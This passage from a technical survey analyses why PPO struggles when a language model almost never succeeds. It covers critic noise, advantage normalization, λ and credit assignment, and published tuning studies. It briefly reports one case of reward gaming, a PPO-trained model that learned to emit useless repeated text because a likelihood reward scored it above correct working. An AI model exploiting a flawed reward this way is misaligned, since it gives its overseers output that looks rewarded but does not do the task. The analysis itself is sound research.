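Dividing by 0.005 turns critic errors of about 0.005 into advantages of about 1. The attempts with the lowest predicted scores now have positive advantages, because their actual scores of zero fell short of the predictions by the least. A more accurate critic would not help much, because the normalized advantages would be the same size even if its predictions varied by only 0.00005.

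When every score is zero, the harm done by the critic's predictions depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, the advantage uses only the prediction made before the token is chosen. This prediction acts as a baseline, and its average effect on the gradient is close to zero, so PPO takes full-sized steps in random directions. Below 1, the advantage also includes predictions made after the token is added, which depend on the token the model chose. At $\lambda=0$, the advantage is $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ everywhere except at the last token, so PPO favors tokens that raise the critic's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

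Without normalization, the noise in this example would be 200 times smaller, but Adam can scale it back up because it divides by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If most batches contain successes, that average stays high and an occasional all-fail batch produces a small step. In a long run of failures, the average falls until the noise produces full-sized steps. By calculation, this takes about 200 consecutive all-fail batches when Adam's averaging constant is 0.95, and about 10,000 at the more common 0.999. If training starts with all-fail batches, the average includes no larger gradients, so even the first steps are close to full size.

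The KL penalty contributes nothing on the first batch, when the policy is identical to its frozen copy. Later it pulls the policy back toward that copy. If a token's probability has doubled since the start and $\beta=0.01$, the penalty is $0.01\times\ln 2$, or about 0.007. That is small next to a score of 1 but larger than the critic noise in the example. Normalization magnifies the penalty too if the developer subtracts it from the reward, but not if the developer puts it in the loss.

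The entropy bonus is also separate from the advantages. It always pushes toward more even probabilities, so its effect accumulates. Over 100 all-fail batches, independent random pushes add up to about ten times the size of one push, while pushes in the same direction add up to 100 times. Even a small entropy coefficient can therefore determine where the policy drifts during a long run of failures.

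Finally, the value loss trains the critic toward 0. This doesn't change the policy if the critic is a separate network, but it does if the two share weights.

In GRPO, when every response in a group fails, the advantages are all zero and contribute nothing to the gradient. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *P^2O*, call this advantage collapse and treat it as a waste of hard problems. The zero advantages are also a safeguard, because GRPO has no critic noise to magnify. A KL or entropy term, or Adam's momentum from earlier batches, may still move the weights a little.

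### One success in sixty-four

Now let one of the 64 attempts succeed, and let the critic make the same prediction for all of them. The mean score is 1/64, about 0.016, and the standard deviation is about 0.124. The normalized advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.016}{0.124}\approx+7.9\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0-0.016}{0.124}\approx-0.13$$

for the success and for each failure. The 63 failures together have as much weight as the success, but wrong answers differ from one another, and their gradients partly cancel. If all 64 gradients had similar lengths and unrelated directions, the success would supply about 98% of the squared length of the update. A single sample therefore largely determines the step.

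Subtracting only the mean gives +0.98 and −0.016, the same ratio, so normalization does not cause this imbalance. Normalization does make the whole update eight times larger, which gives a lone success more influence relative to other batches and to the entropy bonus.

The success also raises the divisor from 0.005 to 0.124, so a critic error of 0.005 changes an advantage by only 0.04. The same error has about 25 times as much effect in the all-fail batch.

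It therefore matters which trajectories the developer normalizes together. If PPO splits the 64 attempts into four minibatches of 16 and normalizes each separately, the one success gets a normalized advantage of +3.9 in its minibatch. The other three minibatches contain only failures, so normalization scales their critic noise up to about 1. Normalizing over a wider mix of prompts keeps the noise small. If the model solves half the prompts in a batch 50% of the time and almost never solves the rest, the standard deviation of the advantages is about 0.35, so normalization raises critic noise of 0.005 to only about 0.014.

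### How a critic learns to predict zero

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) points out that with $\gamma=\lambda=1$, the critic's training target at every token is the final score. When nearly all the targets are 0, the critic can get very close to the lowest possible loss by predicting 0 everywhere. For example, at a success rate of 0.001, always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of 0.001, while the best constant prediction, 0.001, gives 0.000999.

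Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, identify a further pressure toward flat predictions. For a response with $T$ tokens, predictions $v_t$ with mean $\bar v$, and final score $R$, the critic's loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The second part penalizes any variation within the response. After a failure, the loss pushes the prediction toward 0 even at a partial answer that was one step from success. Over enough attempts, the prediction that minimizes the average loss is still the true probability of success, so the penalty slows learning without changing its target. But when successes are rare, this can take a very large number of attempts.

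A critic that predicts 0 everywhere does no harm while every answer fails, because the advantages are also 0. When the first success comes, the critic can't help assign credit, because its prediction did not rise at the steps that mattered. At $\lambda=1$, every token of the successful answer gets a raw advantage of 1. At $\lambda=0.95$, little of the credit from the only prediction error, at the last token, reaches tokens far before it. In a 1,000-token solution, the first token gets a weight of about $5\times10^{-23}$. PPO would strongly reinforce how the model writes its final answer and barely reinforce the reasoning that produced it.

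### Which settings should matter most

The calculations lead to predictions about PPO's settings when nearly every score is 0.

| Setting | Effect when successes are rare | Predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | At p = 0.001, 94% of batches of 64 are all-fail, but only 0.03% of batches of 8,192 | Larger |
| Normalization scope | A narrow scope creates all-fail sets and magnifies critic noise | Whole mixed batch, or no division |
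| λ | Below 1, critic errors bias the policy and early tokens lose credit | 1 for the critic, close to 1 for the policy |
| PPO epochs | Each extra pass repeats the same random push | Fewer |
| Policy learning rate | Gains from successes grow with the step size, damage from noise with its square | Lower |
| KL coefficient | Limits random drift, but also erodes gains between successes | Small |
| Entropy coefficient | No task reward opposes it between successes | Small |

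Batch size, normalization scope and $\lambda$ should matter most, because they determine whether critic noise dominates an update and whether a success reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The learning rate and the number of epochs mostly scale the result. The KL coefficient's effect is the hardest to predict, because the KL penalty limits random drift but also undoes progress. At a success rate of 0.001, about one in 16 batches of 64 responses contains a success, and the penalty can erode the resulting gain during the 15 or so batches before the next success.

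### Tests of advantage normalization

The closest test covers the opposite extreme, where nearly every attempt succeeds. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so that the average score should approach 1. Scores then hardly vary, just as when nearly all are 0. Normalizing the advantages expanded their small range into a large and growing one. Without normalization, the advantages stayed small, training reward was about the same, and accuracy on a separate set of competition problems was better. The arithmetic is the same for all-fail batches, but this experiment did not measure them.

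Results from GRPO fit the idea that critic noise is the problem, since GRPO has no critic and exact scores leave little noise to magnify. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dividing by the standard deviation neither helped nor hurt on mathematics with exact binary scores, but that removing the division helped when rewards were graded and noisy. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, compared normalization by minibatch, by group and not at all in GRPO and found no significant difference.

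*Part I* (2025) reports partly conflicting results. When nearly all the answers in a group were right or nearly all were wrong, the standard deviation became very small, and dropping it made training more stable. Critic noise cannot be the cause of the instability there, but a lone success or failure in a group still gets a very large advantage.

Normalization can also help PPO. In *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (2024), with four random seeds per version, normalization raised the score from 0.77 to 0.89 on a movie-review task but slightly lowered it, from 6.06 to 5.94, on summarization. *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) found that normalization hurt simulated navigation and suggested that small standard deviations early in training might be the cause. Its proposed fixes helped one network architecture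 and made no clear difference to another. Together, these experiments support the mechanism better than they support a general rule to switch normalization off.

### Critic failure on long solutions

The evidence that a bad critic can ruin PPO is much stronger. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems that require long reasoning, scoring answers 1 or −1. After ordinary PPO, the model solved 5.6% of problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, compared with 35.8% after GRPO. A shortage of successes cannot explain the gap, because GRPO learned well from the same kind of scores.

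They traced the failure to two choices that were standard in preference training. The critic started as a copy of a reward model, which had only learned to score finished answers and gave low values to unfinished ones. With $\lambda=0.95$, this error inflated the advantages of early tokens, and the model's answers quickly became much shorter. Using $\lambda$ below 1 in the critic's targets also kept the final score from reaching early tokens.

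Their first fix, value pretraining, freezes the policy, samples answers from it and trains the critic on the actual final scores before the policy changes. The second uses $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets while the policy keeps a lower $\lambda$. With both, PPO reached 41.9%, and the answers no longer collapsed in length. More pretraining was not always better. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

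*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, built a larger recipe on these fixes and then removed its parts one at a time. The full recipe scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for plain PPO.

| Part removed | Score |
|---|---|
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| λ adapted to the answer's length | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the loss | 53 |
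| Extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Several attempts per prompt | 55 |

The three parts that concern the critic and $\lambda$ made the largest differences. The parts in the last two rows, which were meant to make better use of rare successes, mattered much less. But the recipe reached a high score, so successes were not rare for most of training. The ranking might differ on problems where the model almost always fails.

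*VAPO* sets the policy's $\lambda$ from the answer length $l$, using $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha l)$ with $\alpha=0.05$. For 1,000 tokens, $\lambda=0.98$, so the final reward has a weight of 0.13 instead of 0.006 at a token 100 positions before the end. Its weight at the first token is still only about two billionths, so credit for the opening of a solution must come through the critic. This helps explain why the recipe depends so heavily on value pretraining.

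In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that PPO can work without these repairs. They trained Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters with a reward of 1 or 0, $\gamma=\lambda=1$, and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. The largest model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 47.0% DeepSeek reported for its own reinforcement learning on the same base model. Several of their choices match the predictions. Each batch contained 8,192 attempts (64 for each of 128 prompts), and normalization covered the whole batch. The policy took one step per batch, while the critic took 12 steps. The critic started from the base model, so it did not inherit a reward model's bias.

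The study's direct comparisons support two of the predictions. With $\lambda=0.95$, training reward rose more slowly and answer lengths became unstable. Adding a KL penalty to either the reward or the loss slowed training and lowered the final scores. But the study excluded problems that a model never solved in a preliminary test, so it avoided the all-fail case and did not show that PPO can handle it.

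The two groups disagree about $\lambda$ for the policy. Yuan and colleagues got 41.3% at 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99 but only 29.4% at 1, while Hu and colleagues got their best results at 1. The quality of the critic may explain the difference, since a lower $\lambda$ relies more on the critic and Yuan and colleagues had pretrained theirs. Consistent with this, Qi and colleagues found that training at $\lambda=0.99$ was unstable until they confined the critic's predictions to the possible range of 0 to 1. When successes are very rare, the critic has few to learn from, which favors a $\lambda$ close to 1 for the policy too.

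### Better critics and sampled values

Later work from 2026 measures when a critic is worth using. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, track its explained variance, the share of the variation in final scores that its predictions account for:

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\text{Var}(G-V)}{\text{Var}(G)}$$

where $G$ is the final score. At or below zero, the critic adds more noise than it removes. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps, while gradients were unusually large and the success rate was unstable. Pretraining the critic for 200 steps, or using the average score in its place early on, made learning faster and steadier. Adding random noise to a trained critic in a second game, FrozenLake, lowered performance, which shows that critic errors do cause harm.

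Their method uses the critic only when explained variance is positive. Its best success rate on Sokoban was 60%, against 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO. On a shopping task that the starting model completed only 2.5% of the time, it reached 30%, against 25% for PPO and 14% for GRPO. Even an imperfect critic was better than GRPO's group average on these tasks. But when every attempt in a batch fails, $\text{Var}(G)$ is zero, so explained variance is undefined. Using the average score instead of the critic in that case would make every advantage exactly 0, as in GRPO.

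Other fixes change how the critic learns. Li and colleagues applied the critic's loss at only three widely separated positions in each response. The critic's error, measured against many sampled continuations, fell by 36% at a point 30% of the way through the response, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%, and the trained policies improved. *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the critic's squared-error loss with a classification loss and reports gains in mathematics, search and tool use.

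*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang et al., 2026) found that training with this classification loss still collapsed in at least one of three settings, as did every other method it compared with its own. Its method reduces the influence of prompts with widely varying scores on the critic's updates. On programming problems with graded scores, none of its three runs collapsed, while two of three did with the strongest alternative. The gain on AIME, where scores are binary, was smaller, at 1.46 percentage points over PPO in single runs.

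A critic can have high explained variance and still assign credit poorly. In *VinePPO* (2024), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues studied PPO critics with explained variances between 0.7 and 0.9 on school and competition mathematics. They estimated the true value of partial solutions by sampling 256 continuations from each. The critics often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never led to a right answer. For most of training, their accuracy at picking the best of five possible next steps was near chance.

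Their alternative drops the critic, samples nine continuations from each step of a solution, and uses the share that succeed as the value of that step. It matched PPO's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3 times less computing time, even though each update took longer. In *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, Tran, Yao and Yu (2025) get similar estimates with less computation by averaging the scores of attempts that begin with the same text. When every attempt in a group fails, all of these averages are 0.

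Sampled continuations can provide a training signal even when an attempt fails. Suppose an attempt at the 24 puzzle reaches 7 − 8 ÷ 8 = 6 with the 4 still unused, then adds the 4 and gets 10. The attempt scores 0, and if the critic predicts 0 everywhere, the good first steps get no credit. But if the model would finish correctly from 6 one time in ten, nine continuations have a 61% chance of including a success, which would give the step that reached 6 a positive advantage. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested models that already solved many of their training problems, so this benefit for very hard tasks is calculated, not measured. If the model's chance of success is close to zero from every partial answer it writes, the continuations will almost always fail too.

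## What PPO baselines and tuning studies show about sensitivity to settings

Researchers often describe PPO as sensitive to its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size and $\lambda$. Some blame sparse rewards, which the calculations for all-fail batches make plausible, since several settings determine whether noise or a rare success dominates an update. But PPO may be hard to tune whatever the reward. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to vary the same setting on two versions of a task, one where the model rarely succeeds and one where it often does, and check whether the results vary more on the first. Few published experiments come close to this design, and some of the papers that researchers cite for the claim about sparse rewards do not test it.

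### Where the claim comes from

Zheng and colleagues link sparse reward to sensitivity most explicitly. In the introduction to their 2023 study of preference training, they write that PPO suffers from sparse reward and inefficient exploration when applied to language, "making it sensitive to hyperparameters". They offer no experiment or citation for this claim. Their own runs could not have tested it, because the reward came from a preference model, which almost never gives two answers the same score.

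They attribute the instability they observed to a different cause, over-optimization. The policy learned patterns that the preference model scored too highly. Its answers became longer and more predictable. PPO had plenty of signal and the reward kept rising, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the answers better.

Their tuning runs on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model, with a reward that was not sparse, show that some settings matter a great deal. An entropy bonus worked only with a carefully chosen cap, and changing the cap by 10% made training fail. A heavier KL penalty held the policy closer to its starting point and lowered the reward it reached. They found a KL weight of 0.05 critical for stable training, and noted that Anthropic had seen no significant effect from a weight of 0.001. The clipping range $\varepsilon$ and a limit on gradient size made little difference.

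### PPO and a GFlowNet on arithmetic

Two other papers from 2023 are cited as "Hu et al. (2023)". In the first, *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Edward Hu, Jain and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to add and subtract step by step. The model writes part of a calculation, such as "8 + 7 =", and a calculator fills in the result. The calculator handles only two numbers at a time, so the model has to plan the steps. The training data were 1,000 questions with answers and 50 with the full working.

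The reward was a likelihood. For a question $X$, an answer $Y$ and the model's working $Z$, it was the probability that the original language model gives to all three together:

$$R(Z)=p_{\text{LM}}(XZY)$$

They put three worked examples before the text when computing this measure, to make it a better guide. The resulting reward was graded and always above zero, so it was neither binary nor sparse.

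The paper's own method trains the model as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. PPO trains a model to produce the outputs with the highest reward, while a GFlowNet learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If one chain of reasoning has twice the reward of another, the model should write it twice as often.

To see how training achieves this, take a text $z_1z_2\dots z_n$ and compare stopping after token $i$ with continuing to token $j$ and stopping there. If the model's probabilities $q$ are proportional to the rewards, then

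$$\frac{R(z_{1:i})}{R(z_{1:j})}=\frac{q(\text{stop}\mid z_{1:i})}{\Big[\prod_{k=i+1}^{j}q(z_k\mid z_{1:k-1})\Big]\,q(\text{stop}\mid z_{1:j})}$$

The probability of writing the first $i$ tokens is the same in both cases, so it cancels. The training loss takes the logarithm of the mismatch between the two sides, squares it, and sums the squares over every pair $i<j$. This requires no critic or advantage estimates.

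This condition should hold for any text, so the model can learn from text it did not produce, whereas PPO needs samples from its own recent policy. Edward Hu and colleagues drew training texts from the current model, from a copy sampled at a different temperature, and from a replay buffer, which stores earlier texts. For arithmetic, they put the 50 worked solutions in the buffer at the start. Because the loss uses the logarithm of the reward, it is undefined when the reward is exactly 0, so a developer with a binary checker would first have to replace the zeros with a small positive number.

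The percentages of correct answers on new problems were as follows. Training covered only problems with three or four numbers.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no examples in the prompt | 10.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Original model, 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
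| GFlowNet, 50 seed solutions | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet, 25 seed solutions | 48.8 | 56.8 | 24.6 |
| GFlowNet, 10 seed solutions | 58.6 | 52.3 | 20.2 |
| GFlowNet, no seed solutions | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

PPO did badly here, even compared with putting 20 examples in the original model's prompt. But the only reported PPO configuration used a learning rate of 0.0001, four passes over each minibatch and a KL coefficient that started at 0.2 and adapted during training, so the result cannot show how much the settings matter.

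Edward Hu and colleagues attribute PPO's result partly to the reward, which was often higher for bad working than for good. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the PPO-trained model repeated the expression without calling the calculator. The logarithm of its reward was −2.39, against −11.72 for the correct working, so PPO had learned to produce useless text that received about 11,000 times as much reward. The problem was not a shortage of reward, though other settings, such as a stronger KL penalty, might have kept the model closer to sensible answers.

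The seed solutions are more informative about sparse rewards than the PPO baseline. Without them, the GFlowNet scored below PPO at all three lengths. Edward Hu and colleagues suspect that the model could not find good intermediate steps by itself. Much of the GFlowNet's lead over PPO may therefore come from the 50 solutions, since standard PPO has no replay buffer to put them in. The effect of each extra solution is uncertain, because accuracy on problems with three numbers fell when the seeds increased from 10 to 25, and the results have no error ranges.

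The same pattern appeared, less strongly, when they trained a model to judge whether sentences from film reviews were objective or subjective. The model wrote the seed explanations for this task. With 50 labeled examples, leaving out the seeds lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 77.0%, so the method still depended on good initial outputs even though it was designed to find varied ones.

A smaller experiment in the paper does isolate a missing signal in PPO. Edward Hu and colleagues asked a model for random integers between 0 and 100, aiming to make each equally common. PPO with a penalty for invalid outputs taught the model to write valid numbers, but some remained far more common than others. Every valid number earned the same reward, so the expected gradient did not favor the rare ones, and no choice of learning rate would change that. PPO also lacks a signal when every output fails, because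 those rewards are equal too.

### The second Hu et al. (2023), and a third

In the second paper, *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) do say that PPO is hard to tune. They list the random seed, KL penalty, learning rate and batch size among the difficulties, and warn that bad choices can make the policy collapse. They cite earlier work for this and did not run a sweep themselves. Their rewards were preference scores, normalized to center on zero, so they were not sparse either.

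Jian Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a single PPO configuration, using $\lambda=0.95$, a KL coefficient of 0.01, and batches of 1,024 answers with one pass over each. It worked well, so the result is not evidence that PPO was fragile. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model averaged 7.02, against 6.45 for the model after supervised fine-tuning alone. Their preferred method, conditional alignment, averaged 7.06. It writes each answer's score into the prompt during training, and the user later asks for an answer with a high score. They favor it on practical grounds, because it gave about the same quality with around 9% of the computing resources and a much simpler training system.

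A third "Hu et al. (2023)", by Zhiyuan Hu and others, is about dialogue systems. *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents* (Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues, 2024) cites it as an example of using rewards to train a dialogue policy, not to support any claim about tuning. The 2024 paper is much better evidence about sparse rewards than either of the other two.

### A collapse in a dialogue agent

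Lattimer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as a customer-service agent. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to search for hotels, restaurants, trains and attractions, and to make bookings. Each conversation has a list of correct tool calls, and the agent earns a reward when it makes one of them. PPO treated each of the agent's outputs as a separate data point and updated the model after every 64 outputs.

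Lattimer and colleagues found that the policy quickly collapsed when they rewarded only correct tool calls. It collapsed again when they spread each reward backward over the earlier turns, with a discount. Withholding rewards from badly formatted turns did not help either. Training succeeded once they added a reward of 0.1 for every correctly formatted turn, with an extra 1 for a correct tool call. The share of test conversations in which the agent made all the correct calls rose from 34% to 45%.

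Complete success was not especially rare, with a starting rate of 34%, but the reward was sparse because most individual outputs earned nothing. Successes would have occurred much more often if the trainer had given one score to each whole conversation, so the choice of what counts as a trajectory can itself make a reward sparse.

The format reward made nonzero rewards common, and it rewarded the model for keeping to the format that the tools require. If noisy updates damage that format, no tool call can succeed, so a reward for correct calls alone will never repair it. Either effect could have helped, and the experiment does not separate them.

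Lattimer and colleagues also did not measure sensitivity to settings, since they changed the reward and reported only the final configuration. Its small batches, four passes over each batch and $\lambda=0.95$ should be risky when most scores are 0. They describe a minibatch of two instead of one as critical for stability. Larger batches might have prevented the collapse without any format reward, but their computer had only one graphics processor, which limited what they could try.

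The problem with small minibatches does not depend on sparse rewards. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a study of preference training with simulated human feedback, reports that normalizing advantages within each minibatch made PPO unstable when the minibatches were small. The study normalized over the whole batch to fix this.

JOSH, the method Lattimer and colleagues propose, does not use policy gradients. It lets the agent try two responses at each turn, keeps up to eight versions of the conversation going, and drops the others as soon as one reaches a correct tool call. On 631 of 926 training conversations, this search found a path that made every correct call without an error. Training the model to imitate those paths raised the test success rate to 50%, and also training it against the rejected turns raised the rate to 59%. The search gets more attempts per conversation than PPO did, so the comparison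 does not isolate the effect of the learning algorithm. But it does show that the model could produce many successes that ordinary sampling and PPO did not exploit.

### A learning-rate sweep with rare rewards

Robot-control research comes closer to the missing experiment. In *Hindsight Experience Replay Accelerates Proximal Policy Optimization*, Crowder, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) simulated a predator that has 20 steps to catch its prey. It receives a reward of 1 for a catch, −1 if time runs out, and 0 at every other step. They trained the predator 12 times with ordinary PPO and 12 times with PPO plus hindsight experience replay.

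Hindsight replay uses failed attempts by changing the goal afterwards. If the predator ends up in the wrong corner, the software relabels that corner as the target, so the same movements count as a success. The network learns how to reach places in general, which helps it reach the prey. Rewarded attempts become much more common, while the algorithm and the actual task stay the same.

Crowder and colleagues varied the learning rate over three orders of magnitude. In the worst cases, the best median reward differed between the best and worst learning rates by 3,200% for ordinary PPO and by 76% for PPO with hindsight replay. One would expect this if sparse rewards made PPO sensitive to its settings.

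The percentages exaggerate the contrast, though. Rewards here run from −1 to 1, and a percentage change is very large when the lower value is near zero. A rise from 0.02 to 0.66 is a 3,200% increase and a rise from 0.50 to 0.88 is a 76% increase, yet the first rise is less than twice the size of the second. The two worst cases also come from different tasks, one with prey that moves at random and one with prey that flees.

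Besides changing how often rewards occur, hindsight replay adds relabeled examples that PPO would never otherwise see, and those examples might make learning more robust for reasons unrelated to sparsity. Crowder and colleagues did not run the cleaner comparison, in which the predator would have earned a small reward for getting closer. Replay also created a tuning problem because training grew less stable as the predator improved, and they had to limit how far each update could move the policy.

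They also made the task harder by shrinking the distance at which a catch counts. When they cut it to a tenth, PPO's average success rate fell from 48% to 0.08%, and the rate with hindsight replay fell from 94% to 15%. PPO does worse as chance successes become rarer, but the test did not measure how much of that loss better settings could recover.

### How sensitive PPO is when rewards are frequent

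The best measurement of PPO's general sensitivity to its settings comes from *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024). They tested 625 combinations of four settings (two learning rates, the entropy coefficient and $\lambda$) on five simulated walking, running and swimming robots. These tasks reward movement continually, so the algorithm always has something to learn from. They tested several versions of PPO, with 200 runs for each combination, for a total of 4.3 million training runs.

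They define sensitivity as the performance an algorithm loses when it has to use the same settings on every task:

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\max_h\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\Gamma(e,h)$$

Here $E$ is the set of tasks, $h$ is a combination of settings, and $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the score on task $e$, rescaled so that tasks with different units are comparable. Suppose one combination scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two tasks and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. Choosing the best combination for each task gives an average of 0.85. The best single combination for both tasks is the second, which averages 0.65, so $\Phi$ is 0.20.

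PPO was noticeably sensitive by this measure, even though the five tasks are fairly similar. Every form of advantage normalization tested raised PPO's best performance but also made it more sensitive. Performance rose more than sensitivity with ordinary normalization within each minibatch, but less than sensitivity with two methods that divide by the range of recent returns. These results contradict the common view that normalization makes PPO easier to tune, though the experiments did not involve sparse rewards.

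Language-model studies with graded rewards also find that PPO is sensitive to its settings. *AlpacaFarm* chose a KL coefficient of 0.02 for rewards based on human preferences and 0.002 for simulated ones, because the right value depends on the scale of the reward and on when training stops. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) used rewards from an AI judge and tried 16 combinations of four learning rates and four penalties for answers that never end. It reports significant sensitivity and attributes part of it to the penalty, which PPO needed to produce complete answers. After poor results with PPO, the study left it out of tests on a further dataset.

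Researchers could use $\Phi$, the measure from Adkins and colleagues, to test how much sparse rewards add to PPO's sensitivity to settings. They could build two versions of each task, one with frequent rewards and one that rewards only complete success, run the same grid of settings on both and compare the two values of $\Phi$. The tasks would need to be easy enough for PPO to succeed at some settings. If it failed at every setting, all the scores would be about the same, and $\Phi$ would be close to zero even though PPO had not been shown to be robust. Sparse rewards should make tuning matter most at moderate difficulty, where the policy reaches a few successes and learns from them under some settings but drifts away before reaching any under others.

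### Sensitivity to λ on long answers

$\lambda$ is the setting with the most evidence in language models, and most of its effect comes from the delay of rewards rather than their sparsity. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, compares PPO with GRPO on competition mathematics, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda=0.95$, the usual default, but came close at $\lambda=1$. DeepSeek concludes that PPO is highly sensitive to $\lambda$ and that the tuning this requires is a drawback of the algorithm.

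When answers are long, small changes in $\lambda$ have large effects, because the weight of the final reward shrinks exponentially with a token's distance from it.

| λ | Weight of the final reward at the first token of an 8,192-token answer |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 10⁻¹⁸² |
| 0.99 | about 10⁻³⁶ |
| 0.999 | 0.0003 |
| 0.999888 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 |

*Le Critique* (2026) compares the values in the last two rows on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles. It uses 0.999888 so that the first token of an answer of this length keeps about 40% of the final reward. That setting gave clearly higher rewards than $\lambda=1$, both with an ordinary critic and with one given extra information. The curves average only two runs each, but they suggest that a sweep over 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 could miss the best values.

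This sensitivity comes from the length of the answer and would exist even if the model succeeded half the time. Part of it also comes from how developers express the setting. If they chose the number of tokens over which credit should fade and calculated $\lambda$ from that, the same choice could work for both short and long answers. *VAPO* does something similar by setting $\lambda$ from the length of each answer.

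PPO also came close to GRPO on mathematics when Tran and colleagues used it as a baseline. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 81.6% of the problems in the MATH test and GRPO solved 82.4%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 87.4% and 87.6%. Rewards were plentiful on MATH because the two models already solved 68.5% and 71.3% of the problems before this training. On medical exam questions, GRPO led by three to four percentage points.

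*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, describes a project called Logic-RL in which PPO with $\lambda=\gamma=1$ significantly outperformed GRPO on logic puzzles. The survey cautions that this result may not carry over to mathematics or programming. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* also had its best results at these values. Together, the two findings suggest that the default of $\lambda=0.95$ accounts for some of PPO's bad reputation on long answers.

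However, $\lambda=1$ can make training unstable or slow, according to one of the few results that involve both problem difficulty and $\lambda$. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained small reasoning models with PPO on a handful of problems at a time. With $\lambda=1$, training was unstable on four problems from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad questions. On four MATH problems that the model could sometimes solve, training with $\lambda=1$ shortened the model's answers but took far more steps than runs with $\lambda$ below 1, which needed about 40.

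That pattern fits the calculation for all-fail batches, in which the critic's errors produce full-sized random steps at $\lambda=1$. But the test is very small, with only four problems on each side, and the runs with lower $\lambda$ used a different set of eight problems. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* may have trained stably at $\lambda=1$ because it used large batches and solvable problems.

### GRPO has sensitive settings too

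GRPO has no critic or $\lambda$ to tune, but it can still be unstable. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) used GRPO to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model was highly unstable at higher rates, so the paper used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ without a KL penalty and $10^{-7}$ with one. The starting model can therefore change the best learning rate severalfold, even without a critic.

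GRPO also adds a setting, the number of attempts per prompt. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that eight attempts per prompt gave higher accuracy and less variable advantages than two, both for GRPO and for DAPO, a modified version of GRPO.

One can calculate how much of the sensitivity to group size should come from sparse rewards. Increasing group size from two to eight doubles the share of groups with both a success and a failure when the success rate is 0.5, and nearly quadruples it, from about 2% to 7.7%, when the rate is 0.01. Each larger group uses four times as many attempts, so on hard prompts a fixed number of attempts yields almost the same number of informative groups with either size. On easier prompts, the smaller groups yield about twice as many, although each gives a noisier comparison.

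## Controlled tasks where the starting model almost never succeeds

Training on real problems can stall because successes are too rare, the model lacks knowledge, the critic is poor, or a setting is wrong. To separate these causes, several groups have built tasks whose difficulty they can set exactly and compared remedies on versions that the starting model almost never solves. In most of these experiments, changing the training examples helped much more than changing the algorithm or its settings.

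### Prompts whose answers all score about the same

After proving their theorem about reward variation, Razin and colleagues ran experiments on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They used PPO to train two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base. The rewards were graded, and most measured how closely an answer matched a reference text. To estimate how much the rewards varied, they sampled ten answers per prompt from the starting model.

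In three datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no variation between answers. This was most common in NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage, and ToTTo, which asks for a one-sentence description of a table. It was less common in CommonGen. The starting model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so its outputs were all about equally bad.

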